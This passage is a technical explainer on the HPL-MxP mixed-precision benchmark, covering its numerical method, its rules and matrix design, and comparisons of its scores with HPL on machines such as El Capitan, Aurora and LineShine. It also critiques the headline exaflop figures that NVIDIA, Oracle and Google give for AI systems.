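The GMRES limits assume 128-bit arithmetic for the residuals and for the multiplications inside GMRES. HPL-MxP specifies 64-bit arithmetic for the iterations, so the limits are only a rough guide to what the benchmark's method could handle. A companion paper, *A New Analysis of Iterative Refinement and its Application to Accurate Solution* (Carson and Higham, 2017), tested matrices with condition numbers at or beyond the usual limit for the working precision. GMRES-based refinement needed at most three steps in every case.

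GMRES is not guaranteed to converge quickly. For some matrices it makes no progress until the nth iteration, even when the condition number is low. By then the high-precision work would be proportional to n³, like the factorisation, which would cancel out the time saved.

### From extra digits to extra speed

The British mathematician James Wilkinson programmed iterative refinement in 1948, and his colleagues used it on desk calculators and punched-card machines. They factorised the matrix at the machine's normal precision and computed the residuals at twice that precision to get a more accurate answer. Until the 1970s, many computers could do this with little extra computation.

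In 2006, Julie Langou and colleagues, including Dongarra and Luszczek, used refinement to gain speed instead. They factorised in 32-bit arithmetic, which was about twice as fast as 64-bit, and used refinement to recover the lost digits. Arioli and Duff later showed by example that this refinement may fail to converge. They also showed that a flexible form of GMRES gives the desired accuracy under fairly mild conditions.

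The potential gain grew when chip makers added 16-bit arithmetic and then matrix units. In 2018 Haidar, Tomov, Dongarra and Higham built solvers for the tensor cores of NVIDIA's V100. According to Kashi and colleagues, the solvers were four times as fast as an FP64 factorisation on diagonally dominant matrices, in which each diagonal entry is larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined. They were three times as fast in the worst case, with a condition number of about 10^5. When a matrix had both positive and negative eigenvalues, refinement generally took more iterations and sometimes stalled. The HPL-MxP website lists the 2018 paper and both Carson and Higham papers among the benchmark's references.

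The benchmark appeared in 2019 as HPL-AI, and Oak Ridge's Summit was the first machine to run it, according to RIKEN's *HPL-AI* page. In 2020, Fugaku became the first computer to exceed one exaflop/s on any floating-point benchmark, reaching 1.42 exaflop/s in mixed precision. *Implementation and Numerical Techniques for One Eflop/s HPL-AI Benchmark on Fugaku* (Imamura, Kudo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team had no reference code for large systems to start from. The benchmark's name changed around the end of 2022. *Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks*, by Oak Ridge researchers, still used "HPL-AI" that year, while a software record by Lu, Matheson and colleagues (March 2023) gives both names. The new name is more accurate because the benchmark involves no AI model and only tests the kind of arithmetic that AI chips do fastest.

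### What counts as a valid run

The benchmark gives sites a lot of freedom in how they compute the answer but checks the result strictly. Dongarra and Luszczek set out these conditions:

- The low-precision solver must be numerically equivalent to an LU factorisation, with (2/3)n³ + O(n²) operations.
- The scaled residual, from the same formula that HPL uses, must be below 16.
- Refinement must converge within 50 iterations.
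- The measured time must include any balancing or scaling of the matrix, the factorisation, the refinement and the conversion of the answer back to the original scale. It excludes only the final check.

Dongarra and Luszczek describe the limit of 16 as HPL's own standard, although the threshold in HPL's documentation is about 1. The two limits differ by little more than one decimal digit out of sixteen. The formula divides by n because rounding errors accumulate as a problem grows, so the same limit can apply to problems of any size.

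Balancing evens out the sizes of the matrix entries, and scaling brings them within the range of the narrow format. Dongarra told The Next Platform that many scientific programs use values above 65,504, the FP16 maximum, and would have to scale them. Both steps take time proportional to n², so including them in the measured time adds little to a large run. Including them also stops a site from preparing the matrix without counting the time.

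The cap of 50 iterations limits how crude the factors can be. A typical run needs only a few iterations, and a run that exceeds the cap doesn't count, however accurate its final answer.

The benchmark also has a minimum precision, which is now 16-bit floating point. This limit became important when sites began submitting FP8 results around the SC25 supercomputing conference in late 2025. According to Lockwood's *HPL-MxP*, switching from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubled the score for solving the same problem to the same accuracy.

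### A matrix that needs no pivoting

HPL-MxP avoids HPL's pivot searches and row swaps by using a matrix with large numbers on its diagonal. Elimination divides by each diagonal entry in turn. If these entries are much larger than the ones below them, the multipliers stay small without reordering the rows.

HPL-MxP's *Rules* set each diagonal entry to the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. If those entries are random numbers between −1 and 1, the sum is about n/2 for an n-by-n matrix. In a problem the size of Aurora's, that is about 29 million, more than 400 times the largest FP16 number. Dividing other entries by the diagonal gives multipliers below 0.00000004, which are far too small for FP16 to hold at full precision. An FP16 program would have to rescale the numbers, but BF16 has enough range to store them directly.

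A diagonal this large also makes the problem very easy. In their 2025 paper, Dongarra and Luszczek say that multiplying the diagonal by n is suitable for debugging but "should not" be done in official runs. It makes the off-diagonal entries underflow (round to zero) and the solution predictable without much of the computation that the benchmark is meant to test. The diagonal in the published rules is nearly the same size, so it seems open to the same criticism. The combined effect of the random entries grows only as √n, so at Aurora's size, dividing each entry of b by the matching diagonal entry would give x to more than three digits. Each pass of refinement with the diagonal alone would add about as many more. Only the requirement to perform an LU factorisation rules this out.

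Dongarra and Luszczek ran experiments to test how large the diagonal actually needs to be. They factorised random n × n matrices in FP64, with n up to 46,340, entries between −1 and 1, and no enlarged diagonal. They used pivoting and recorded the largest pivot, the largest number that elimination divided by. It grew roughly as √n, mostly falling between (5/8)√n and √n, or about 135 to 215 for the biggest matrices. The largest pivot always came in the last 1% of the columns, where the most updates had accumulated.

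Switching pivoting off made the smallest residuals 100 to 1,000 times larger and the worst cases up to 100,000 times larger. The results also varied much more from one matrix to the next. An FP64 calculation that loses five of its sixteen digits still gives a usable answer, but FP16 has only about three digits to lose.

Dongarra and Luszczek conclude that the diagonal should be scaled by about √n, to match the pivots that HPL would have chosen. At Aurora's size, this factor would be about 7,600 instead of 29 million. A site could use a smaller factor and accept more refinement iterations. They also describe an earlier generator with a smaller diagonal. On its larger matrices, GMRES took over 700 iterations without the LU factors. A matrix like that can't be solved within the 50-iteration cap without a useful factorisation.

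### How much easier is it than HPL?

Lockwood calls HPL-MxP "a problematic benchmark" because its matrices are well-conditioned, the lack of pivoting reduces communication between processors, and the score rewards low precision above everything else. The benchmark's developers and users largely agree on these facts. Goto and colleagues mention the reduced communication on Aurora, and Kashi and colleagues write that the diagonally dominant matrix is used both to avoid pivoting and to reduce the number of refinement iterations.

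HPL's own matrix would be a much harder test of the method. The condition number of a purely random matrix typically grows in proportion to n, so for LineShine's 37.6 million unknowns it would be in the tens of millions or higher. That is over a thousand times the limit for plain refinement from FP16 factors, though within the theoretical range of GMRES. The program would also need pivoting and the messages it requires.

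Dongarra and Luszczek defend the design on practical grounds. A benchmark for the largest machines needs a matrix that thousands of processors can generate at any size. LU factorization without pivoting must produce usable factors, and the matrix must be hard enough that GMRES won't work without them. Dongarra and Luszczek accept that pivoting may be worthwhile in particular applications. These requirements make sense for a hardware test, and the √n diagonal would meet them better than the one in the published rules, but they don't make the benchmark representative of equation-solving in general. insideHPC (2021) reported that Dongarra expected it to complement HPL rather than replace it.

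The 2018 solvers, which used pivoting and ran on the same V100 chips as Summit, give some idea of how much the easy matrix matters. They gained a factor of four on diagonally dominant matrices and three on the hardest ones that still converged, so an easier matrix raised the speed-up by only about a third in those tests. Summit ran HPL-MxP 9.5 times as fast as HPL, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the absence of pivoting and from Summit's much larger problem, in which refinement takes up a smaller share of the time. A laboratory whose equations need pivoting could use the same method but should expect a smaller speed-up than the benchmark suggests, and for some matrices the refinement won't converge.

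## Why does the same machine score three to eleven times higher on the mixed-precision benchmark?

A machine scores higher on HPL-MxP than on HPL mostly because its chips multiply 16-bit numbers several times faster than FP64 numbers. Storing smaller numbers and skipping pivoting also raise the HPL-MxP score, while the steps that stay in high precision limit it. The table gives both scores for five machines.

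| Machine | HPL-MxP, credited exaflop/s | HPL, measured FP64 exaflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 1.809 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 1.012 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 1.353 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 2.198 | 3.6 |
| Fugaku | 2.00 | 0.442 | 4.5 |

The first four HPL-MxP scores are the ones TOP500 (2026) announced in June, when LineShine entered the HPL-MxP ranking in fourth place. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier kept the top three places in November with the same scores, according to the Russian publisher Open Systems in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). Fugaku's score dates from November 2020. It still ranked eighth five years later, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025).

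The HPL-MxP ranking differs from the TOP500's. LineShine leads on HPL by more than 20%, but its HPL-MxP score is less than half of El Capitan's. Aurora ranks above Frontier on HPL-MxP despite being a quarter slower in FP64.

### The chip's speed ratio and how much of it survives

Each score is a theoretical peak multiplied by the share of that peak the run achieved, so the ratio of the two scores splits into two parts:

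ratio = (16-bit peak ÷ FP64 peak) × (share of 16-bit peak on HPL-MxP ÷ share of FP64 peak on HPL)

The processors in LineShine and Fugaku have an FP16 peak four times their FP64 peak. El Capitan's FP16 peak is an estimated 43.7 exaflop/s, based on about 44,500 AMD chips with a dense peak of 981 teraflop/s each. The FP64 peaks are the TOP500's Rpeak figures.

| Machine | FP16 peak ÷ FP64 peak | Share of FP16 peak, HPL-MxP | Share of FP64 peak, HPL | Ratio of scores |
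|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 4 | 93% | 82% | 4.5 |
| LineShine | 4 | 72% | 80% | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 15.5 | 38% | 64% | 9.2 |

LineShine's ratio of 3.6 is therefore roughly what its chips allow. TOP500 attributes the modest gain to the machine's CPU-only design, but the factor of four matters more than the type of chip. LineShine's CPUs contain matrix units, and their designers could have devoted more of the silicon to 16-bit arithmetic. Even a perfect HPL-MxP run, at 10.9 exaflop/s, would raise LineShine's ratio only to 5.

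El Capitan gets less than 40% of its FP16 peak, probably because of data movement. The same memory and network can deliver four times as many 16-bit numbers per second as 64-bit ones. On LineShine and Fugaku, arithmetic also speeds up fourfold, so it stays in the same balance with data delivery as in HPL. On El Capitan, arithmetic speeds up much more than data delivery, so the matrix units are idle for more of the time.

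El Capitan's chip ratio of 15.5 depends on the choice of FP64 peak. The machine's Rpeak works out to about 63 teraflop/s per chip, which is close to the chip's vector peak. AMD lists twice that for the chip's FP64 matrix units. Using the matrix peak would lower the chip ratio to about 8 and the HPL efficiency to 32%, but the ratio of the scores would still be 9.2.

JUPITER Booster also loses much of its chip's ratio. Its GPUs belong to the same generation as the H100, whose 16-bit matrix peak is about fifteen times its FP64 peak. JUPITER first registered an HPL-MxP result in November 2025, according to MEXT (2025), Japan's science ministry. LineShine took fourth place the following June with 7.92 exaflop/s, so JUPITER's score must be lower than that, and the ratio of its HPL-MxP score to its HPL score is below 8.

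The largest ratio on the June 2026 list was 24.4, for CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. CHIE-4 uses NVIDIA's B200, whose dense 16-bit peak is more than fifty times its FP64 peak, partly because the designers cut back FP64. A high ratio isn't evidence of a better machine, because a chip maker can raise it by making FP64 slower.

### Two runs on Aurora

Aurora's ratio of 11.5 is the highest of the five, and Goto and colleagues give enough detail to compare the two runs that produced it. The matrix sizes, cycles, operation counts and times in the table below are calculated from their figures.

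| | HPL | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,234 | 9,500 |
| Unknowns, n | 28,773,888 | 57,693,696 |
| Bytes per stored matrix entry | 8 (FP64) | 2 (BF16) |
| Stored matrix, petabytes | 6.62 | 6.66 |
| Block width, columns | 384 | 1,536 |
| Elimination cycles | 74,932 | 37,561 |
| Processes | 55,404 | 19,000 |
| Credited operations, FLOP | 1.59 × 10^22 | 1.28 × 10^23 |
| Score, exaflop/s | 1.012 | 11.64 |
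| Time | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The two matrices take up almost the same memory:

8 × 28,773,888² ≈ 6.62 × 10^15 bytes
2 × 57,693,696² ≈ 6.66 × 10^15 bytes

An n × n matrix has n² entries, so cutting each entry to a quarter of its size makes room for twice as many unknowns. The credited work grows with n³:

(57,693,696 ÷ 28,773,888)³ ≈ 2.005³ ≈ 8.06

HPL-MxP thus credits the second run with 8.06 times as many operations as the first, and the run took 70% of the time, so its score is 11.5 times as high (8.06 ÷ 0.70). A little of the difference comes from the 266 extra nodes, and the ratio per node is 11.2.

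The mixed-precision run gets credit for eight times as many operations, but the machine also has about eight times as much arithmetic to do, so the credit alone doesn't raise the score. The larger matrix helps indirectly, because the chips do more arithmetic for each byte they move. Over a whole run, the panels and rows that the processes send each other add up to one full matrix. If Aurora's code sends them in BF16, the format it stores them in, both runs broadcast roughly 6.6 petabytes, but the mixed-precision run does about eight times as much arithmetic with that data.

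The smaller entries also let the engineers use blocks four times as wide, so each update performs 3,072 operations on each number in the trailing matrix, up from 768. The program solved for twice as many unknowns in half as many cycles, and each cycle contained on average sixteen times as much credited arithmetic. Processes wait for one another in every cycle, so fewer, larger cycles leave less idle time.

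The HPL-MxP run did not use pivoting, so it also avoided the row swaps that had slowed the last part of the HPL run. Its speed rose during a short warm-up, stayed high for a long stretch and then declined gradually as communication took up more of each cycle.

With less communication to handle, the engineers could also run two processes per node instead of six, with each process controlling three GPUs. Wide blocks make the CPUs take a lot of time to solve small triangular systems with the factors of each panel, so the engineers used fewer processes to reduce competition for the CPUs.

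It is unknown how much each of these changes contributed, because Goto and colleagues had too little time on the full machine to change one setting at a time. They label most of their explanations as inferences from the hardware's design rather than measurements. They attribute Aurora's narrow lead over Frontier on HPL-MxP partly to BF16 storage and partly to the matrix units in Aurora's CPUs.

### The work that stays slow

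A small amount of slow work can cancel much of the gain from fast arithmetic. Suppose 97% of an HPL run's time went to work that became sixteen times faster, and the other 3% didn't change. The new run time would be 0.97/16 + 0.03, or about 9% of the old one, so the overall speed-up would be 11 instead of 16.

In HPL-MxP, the slow work includes the FP64 refinement, the parts of the factorisation that use 32-bit arithmetic, and the messages between nodes. The measured time includes all of this, but the operation count excludes the refinement. The formula in Dongarra and Luszczek gives (2/3)n³ + (3/2)n² operations, which covers one factorisation and one solution with the factors, however many refinement passes the program needs.

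Aurora's two HPL-MxP submissions give an idea of how much the CPUs affect the score. The machine scored 10.6 exaflop/s in May 2024 and 11.64 that November. The clearest change was the use of the CPUs' matrix units (Intel's AMX) for low-precision panel factorisation and parts of the refinement. Speed per node rose by 6.7%, from 1.148 to 1.225 petaflop/s, and the rest of the increase came from running on more nodes. Goto and colleagues treat 6.7% as the most AMX could have contributed, because the state of the system also differed between the two runs.

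The slow work weighs more heavily on small systems. In tests by Dell Technologies, the ratio rose with the number of nodes:

| Nodes | HPL, measured FP64 teraflop/s | HPL-MxP, credited teraflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 1,435 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 752 | 3,494 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1,489 | 8,199 | 5.5 |

Going from one node to four raised the HPL score fourfold, as expected, but raised the HPL-MxP score 5.7-fold. The extra gain most likely arose because more nodes can hold a larger matrix, and refinement takes up a smaller share of a larger run. A ratio measured on a few nodes will therefore understate the ratio the same chips can reach in a full-size machine.

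### Better software on the same machine

A machine's ratio can also change long after it is installed. Buck, in *World’s Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record*, reported that Summit, Oak Ridge's previous flagship, first scored 445 petaflop/s on the mixed-precision benchmark, then called HPL-AI, against 148 on HPL, a ratio of 3. Summit later reached a ratio of 9.5 with the same V100 chips, so better software and tuning roughly tripled its mixed-precision score.

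Frontier improved in the same way. It scored 6.86 exaflop/s in May 2022 and 9.95 a year later, according to OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge that runs it. Its current score of 11.4 is two-thirds higher than the first. Frontier was still unfinished when the benchmark program was ready for testing in mid-2021, so the engineers first tuned the program on Summit.

HPL scores change too. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists a new HPL measurement for El Capitan, the 1.809 exaflop/s used here, which lowered its ratio slightly even though its HPL-MxP score did not change. A machine's two scores may come from different years, node counts and software versions, so small differences between ratios mean little. The gap between LineShine's 3.6 and Aurora's 11.5 is far too large to explain this way, though LineShine's result is its first and may well improve.

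### What the credited rate means

An HPL-MxP score is the operation count of an HPL run of the same size, divided by the time the machine took to reach an FP64-accurate answer. Lockwood describes it as the number of FP64 operations per second the problem would have required. Dongarra and Luszczek write that the results "are not the traditional flop/s" because different stages use different kinds of floating-point operations, and they give large scores in "Exa-OP" instead.

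The score reflects how quickly the machine solves the system. Aurora's mixed-precision run solved 57.7 million equations in 3.1 hours and had to meet an FP64 accuracy standard. At its HPL speed, Aurora would have needed about 35 hours to solve the same system in FP64, if the matrix had fitted in memory. A laboratory with a large dense system as easy to solve as the benchmark's could expect a similar speedup.

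El Capitan's mixed-precision score of 16.7 exaflop/s is almost six times its theoretical FP64 peak of 2.821 exaflop/s, so the benchmark does not measure the rate of FP64 arithmetic. Buck's article is therefore misleading in its headline and in its opening line that Summit "just got almost three times faster". NVIDIA and Oak Ridge had run a different test on an unchanged machine, and a program that needed FP64 throughout ran no faster than before.

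Lockwood calls HPL-MxP essentially a measurement of matrix-unit speed in whatever format the site chooses. Large runs do spend most of their time on matrix-unit arithmetic, but their scores don't closely follow peak speeds. El Capitan's FP16 peak is four times LineShine's, while its HPL-MxP score is only 2.1 times as high. The score also depends on how well a machine keeps its matrix units supplied with data, which a peak figure leaves out.

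HPL-MxP doesn't measure the speed of AI training either. Its website describes the aim as highlighting the convergence of scientific computing and AI, and Dell Technologies calls the benchmark a "more realistic representation" of the mixed-precision work in deep learning and large language models. It resembles that work in its large 16-bit matrix multiplications, with sums kept at higher precision. But training a language model also involves attention, the exchange of weight updates between chips and the storage of intermediate results, and it never requires factorising a matrix with tens of millions of rows. Many developers now train in FP8, which the benchmark's 16-bit minimum excludes. A training run on El Capitan could reach a higher or lower share of FP16 peak than HPL-MxP's 38%, and only timing the run would show which.

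### Fugaku in 2020

People have confused which rate a number refers to since at least June 2020, when Fugaku set a record of 1.42 exaflop/s. That was a credited HPL-AI rate, which Dongarra and Luszczek compared with an HPL result of slightly over 0.4 exaflop/s. In November 2020, Fugaku reached its current scores of 2.00 exaflop/s on HPL-AI and 0.442 exaflop/s on HPL.

News reports described Fugaku as an exascale computer. ITPro's *Japan's Fugaku retains title as world’s fastest supercomputer* gives a different basis for that description, a peak above one exaflop/s "in singly or further-reduced precision". That is also true, because Fugaku's theoretical peak is 0.537 exaflop/s in FP64, and its processors run twice as fast in FP32 (about 1.07 exaflop/s) and four times as fast in FP16 (about 2.15 exaflop/s).

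Fugaku has never come close to one exaflop/s in FP64, and its theoretical peak is below that speed. Frontier was the first machine on the TOP500 to reach it on HPL, in May 2022, almost two years after Fugaku's mixed-precision result.

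## Where do the exaflops in AI system announcements come from?

Most of them come from multiplication. A company takes the number of chips in a system, multiplies it by one chip's peak rate in the narrowest number format the chip supports, and often multiplies again for sparsity, the credit for skipped zeros:

announced figure = chips × dense peak per chip × sparsity factor (often 2)

A vendor can calculate an exaflop figure from the chips' peak rates without running a program or even building the machine. Oracle (2024), for example, advertised clusters of up to 16,384 H100s with "up to 65 ExaFLOPS of performance" without specifying the number format. The H100 has a dense FP8 peak of 1.979 petaflop/s. Doubling that for sparsity and multiplying by 16,384 gives 64.8 exaflop/s, so Oracle's figure is almost certainly a sparse FP8 peak. The FP64 matrix peak of the same chips is 1.1 exaflop/s.

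### One rack, from sparse FP4 down to FP64

NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and has a headline figure of 3.6 exaflop/s. The first two columns of numbers below come from NVIDIA's published specifications for the rack, and the other two are calculated by division.

| Format | Rack peak, petaflop/s | Peak per GPU, petaflop/s | Times slower than the row above | Racks needed for one peak exaflop/s |
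|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 3,600 | 50 | – | 0.28 |
| FP4, dense | 2,520 | 35 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| FP8, dense | 1,260 | 17.5 | 2 | 0.79 |
| FP16 or BF16, dense | 288 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| TF32, dense | 144 | 2 | 2 | 6.9 |
| FP32 | 9.36 | 0.130 | 15 | 107 |
| FP64, native | 2.4 | 0.033 | 3.9 | 417 |

The last row is 1,500 times slower than the first. Removing the credit for sparsity accounts for a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 on the H100, so halving a sparse Rubin figure gives a dense figure that is too low. The biggest single drop is fifteenfold, from TF32 to FP32. TF32 is just a shortened FP32, but it runs on the matrix units, while FP32 runs on the vector units, which do far fewer operations per cycle.

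The last row gives only the native FP64 rate. An earlier version of the specifications, which Wccftech reproduced, separately listed 14.4 petaflop/s for FP64 matrix products. That is six times the native rate because the chip emulates FP64 on its low-precision units.

A chip's peak rates at different precisions are easy to confuse. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) models how fast Rubin could do FP64-grade work on its FP8 units. Until early July 2026, the paper put Rubin's dense FP8 peak at about 4 petaflop/s. The correct figure is 17.5, or 4.4 times as much. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, traced the error to third-party lists that had apparently given the chip's 16-bit rate as its FP8 rate, and he had to revise the paper's Rubin estimates.

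NVIDIA does the same multiplication for whole sites. It rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 2,000 exaflop/s (2 zettaflop/s) in sparse FP4, 1,400 in dense FP4, 700 in FP8 and 160 in 16-bit formats. Its list for the site ends at TF32 and gives no FP64 figure. At 33 teraflop/s per GPU, the FP64 peak would be about 1.3 exaflop/s, less than half of LineShine's.

### Seven exaflops in one rack

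In June 2026, at the ISC supercomputing conference in Hamburg, NVIDIA (2026) announced a denser Rubin rack for scientific computing, with up to 144 GPUs. NVIDIA promised "more than 7 exaflops of AI for science" and 5 petaflops of native FP64. It didn't give the format of the first number, but only the sparse FP4 row of the table fits, since 144 × 50 petaflop/s is 7.2 exaflop/s. Dense FP4 gives only 5.0 exaflop/s. For FP64, 144 × 33 teraflop/s is 4.8 petaflop/s, which NVIDIA rounded up to 5.

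The release also described the rack as "on par with systems on the TOP500". That is plausible for the bottom of the list. The machine in 500th place has a measured HPL speed of 2.857 petaflop/s. To match it, the rack would have to reach about 60% of its 5-petaflop FP64 peak, and four of the top five machines exceed that percentage. But the comparison is valid only for the FP64 figure. Using the 7 exaflops instead would put a single rack above LineShine, which measured 2.198 exaflop/s. NVIDIA expected manufacturers to start selling the racks in the fourth quarter of 2026, so in June both figures could only be theoretical peaks.

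According to Lockwood, NVIDIA first called its 72-GPU Rubin rack the NVL144, counting the two silicon dies in each GPU package separately, then went back to NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. The number 144 is therefore ambiguous, since it has referred both to a rack with 3.6 exaflop/s of peak sparse FP4 performance and to one with twice as much.

### Zettaflops to order

In its 2024 release, Oracle also offered what it called the first zettascale cloud cluster, with up to 131,072 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and a peak of 2.4 zettaflops. That is 18.3 petaflop/s per GPU, close to the B200's sparse FP4 peak of 18. The H100 cluster in the same release was rated at 65 exaflops in sparse FP8. The new cluster's figure is 37 times as high, with a factor of eight coming from more chips, a factor of two from the narrower format, and the remaining 2.3 from the faster chip. In FP64, at the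 roughly 40 teraflop/s per B200 that Matsuoka gives, the zettascale cluster would have a peak of about 5.2 exaflop/s.

Oracle was taking orders for the cluster at the time, and the GPUs weren't due until the first half of 2025. Doug Eadline, who writes about supercomputing for HPCwire, objected to such announcements. TechRadar's *How do these 'snort your coffee' numbers arise?* quotes his complaint that the label "AI zetaFLOPS" is silly "because no AI was run on this unfinished machine".

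A year later Oracle (2025) announced a larger cluster, Zettascale10, with up to 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs and 16 zettaflops of peak performance. The announcement's subheading advertised "10X the amount of zettaFLOPS" without naming a baseline. The peak figure is 6.7 times that of the 2024 cluster.

Oracle's new figure comes to exactly 20 petaflop/s for each of the 800,000 GPUs. Oracle didn't name the GPU, and 20 petaflop/s is the sparse FP4 peak of the GPUs in both GB200 and GB300 systems. Their FP64 peaks are very different because NVIDIA redesigned the later chip around FP4. Matsuoka puts the FP64 peak at about 40 teraflop/s for the B200 generation and about 1.3 teraflop/s for the B300. Depending on the model, the 800,000 GPUs could therefore have a total FP64 peak of about 32 exaflop/s or about 1 exaflop/s, so no single rate for converting FP4 to FP64 would work for both.

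### Ironwood against El Capitan

The best-known comparison between an AI system and a supercomputer dates from April 2025, when Google introduced Ironwood, the seventh generation of its in-house AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Google's announcement, *Ironwood* (2025), puts a full "pod" of 9,216 connected chips at 42.5 exaflops, "more than 24x the compute power of the world's largest supercomputer", and gives the speed of that supercomputer, El Capitan, as 1.7 exaflops.

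The first number is the usual product, 9,216 chips × 4.614 petaflop/s. The main text gives no format for it, but the chart captions identify the peaks as FP8. The second number is El Capitan's HPL score at the time. Google had therefore calculated:

42.52 exaflop/s (FP8, peak) ÷ 1.742 exaflop/s (FP64, measured) = 24.4

DatacenterDynamics's report on the launch pointed out that the formats didn't match. Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform, a trade publication, called the comparison "perfectly silly" and estimated what each machine could do in the same formats. The figures below, except those in the last row, come from his analysis as reported in TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best*.

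| | Ironwood pod | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,216 | 44,544 |
| FP16 peak, exaflop/s | 21.26 | 43.68 |
| FP8 peak, exaflop/s | 42.52 | 87.36 |
| Cost to build | $445 million | $600 million |
| Cost per teraflop/s of FP16 peak | $21 | $14 |
| HPL, measured FP64 exaflop/s | none published | 1.742 |

El Capitan has 2.05 times the pod's peak in either low-precision format. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* independently reached nearly the same answer. It multiplied a slightly lower chip count, 43,808, by AMD's FP8 rate of 1.96 petaflop/s and got at least 85 exaflop/s. The cost figures are weaker evidence because Prickett Morgan had to estimate many of the inputs and described the comparison as imperfect.

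The two ways of comparing the machines differ by a factor of about 50. Part of this comes from comparing a peak with a measured score. According to the blog post *Colossus versus El Capitan*, El Capitan's FP64 peak was then 2.746 exaflop/s, 1.6 times its HPL score. The rest comes from the number format, because El Capitan's FP8 peak is about 32 times its FP64 peak. ITdaily noted that multiplying the HPL score by eight, the ratio of FP64 to FP8 bit widths, would give only 13.6 exaflop/s and make Google's pod appear faster.

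Chip for chip, Ironwood does compare well with El Capitan in FP8. One Ironwood chip has 2.4 times the peak of one El Capitan chip, and the pod reaches almost half of the supercomputer's peak with about a fifth as many chips. Google also evidently knew how to match formats, since it noted in a caption that the chart's FP8 figures for two older TPUs are emulated because those chips don't support FP8 natively.

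The claim became less accurate as it spread. VentureBeat's headline credited the "chip" with 24 times the power of the fastest supercomputer, but Google's figure was for 9,216 chips. A single Ironwood chip's FP8 peak is about 1/19,000 of El Capitan's.

ITdaily asked Google for a response, and Google updated its post on 23 April, two weeks after the launch. The update didn't correct the comparison, and the sentence about El Capitan was still in the post in July 2026. The visible change from the original figures, as reproduced by TechPowerUp, is in memory bandwidth, which went from 7.2 to 7.37 terabytes per second.

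### Pods, racks and generations

Google's next announcement left out El Capitan but changed the number format. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, put a 9,600-chip pod of the TPU 8t training chip at 121 exaflops, "nearly 3x" the previous generation, without giving the format in the text. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* identifies the 121 exaflops as FP4, whereas the 42.5 exaflops for Ironwood, the previous generation, were FP8. If the new chip runs FP8 at half its FP4 rate, which is common but not certain here, a pod's FP8 peak has grown by only about 1.4 times. Only customers who can move a model from FP8 to FP4 would get closer to the full threefold gain.

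The choice of precision also affects comparisons with older TPUs. *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (Prickett Morgan, 2025) lists a pod of the earlier v5p chips at 4.11 exaflop/s in BF16. Ironwood's pod is 5.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, but comparing its FP8 figure with the older pod's BF16 figure would raise the ratio to 10.3.

Comparing peaks in the same format can still mislead if the systems differ in size. Tom's Hardware compared the Ironwood pod's 42.5 exaflop/s with 0.36 for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, both FP8 peaks. The pod's lead comes from having 9,216 chips, 128 times as many as the rack's 72. Per chip, NVIDIA's GPU is slightly faster, at 5.0 petaflop/s against 4.6. Tom's Hardware made the comparison to show how many chips each design can connect directly, which is an advantage for Google in running very large models.

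### One machine with both figures, and one with neither

JUPITER, the German supercomputer in fifth place on the TOP500, has a measured FP64 score and several published AI figures, so the figures can be compared. At the inauguration in September 2025, its European funding body said it was capable of one exaflop, and of up to 80 exaflop/s "with 8 bit precision and sparse matrices" (EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025)). That is more detail than press releases usually give. On the same day, NVIDIA advertised "up to 90 exaflops of AI performance" for the same machine without stating the format (NVIDIA's *Now Live*). In December, slides by Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025), which runs the machine, listed more than 40 exaflop/s in FP8.

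Lockwood counts 23,536 GPUs in JUPITER's main section. They belong to the H100's generation and have the same FP8 peak:

23,536 × 1.979 petaflop/s = 46.6 exaflop/s (FP8, dense)
23,536 × 3.958 petaflop/s = 93.2 exaflop/s (FP8, sparse)

The Jülich figure is therefore a conservative dense peak, while the other two are sparse peaks that differ in rounding or assumed clock speed. None of the three is wrong, although the highest is more than twice the lowest.

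JUPITER's "one exaflop" had not yet been measured when politicians opened the machine. Its only HPL result at the time was 0.793 exaflop/s from 4,650 of its 5,884 nodes, or 42.6 teraflop/s per GPU. At that rate, all of its GPUs together would reach 1.003 exaflop/s, so the claim was a reasonable extrapolation. The full machine later ran HPL for two hours and seven minutes and scored 1.000184 exaflop/s. According to Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, the run seems to have used every node, which real programs are unlikely to manage because a machine of that size nearly always has some nodes out of order.

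Colossus, the cluster xAI built in Memphis to train AI models, has no published HPL score. It started with 100,000 H100s. *Colossus versus El Capitan* estimates its FP64 matrix peak at 6 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's. The same chips peak at 99 exaflop/s in dense 16-bit formats and 396 in sparse FP8. If Colossus reached the same share of its peak on HPL as Microsoft's Eagle, which also uses H100s, it would score roughly 4 exaflop/s and lead the TOP500 by a wide margin.

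That estimate could easily be too high. Eagle's score is about a seventh of 4 exaflop/s, and efficiency tends to be harder to maintain on a larger machine. The blog post lists reasons why a company might not submit a score, including an inadequate network, insufficient stability and a TOP500 rank not being a priority. *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI has since expanded the cluster to more than 200,000 GPUs, so even the peak depends on the date and on which chips xAI added.

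### National totals

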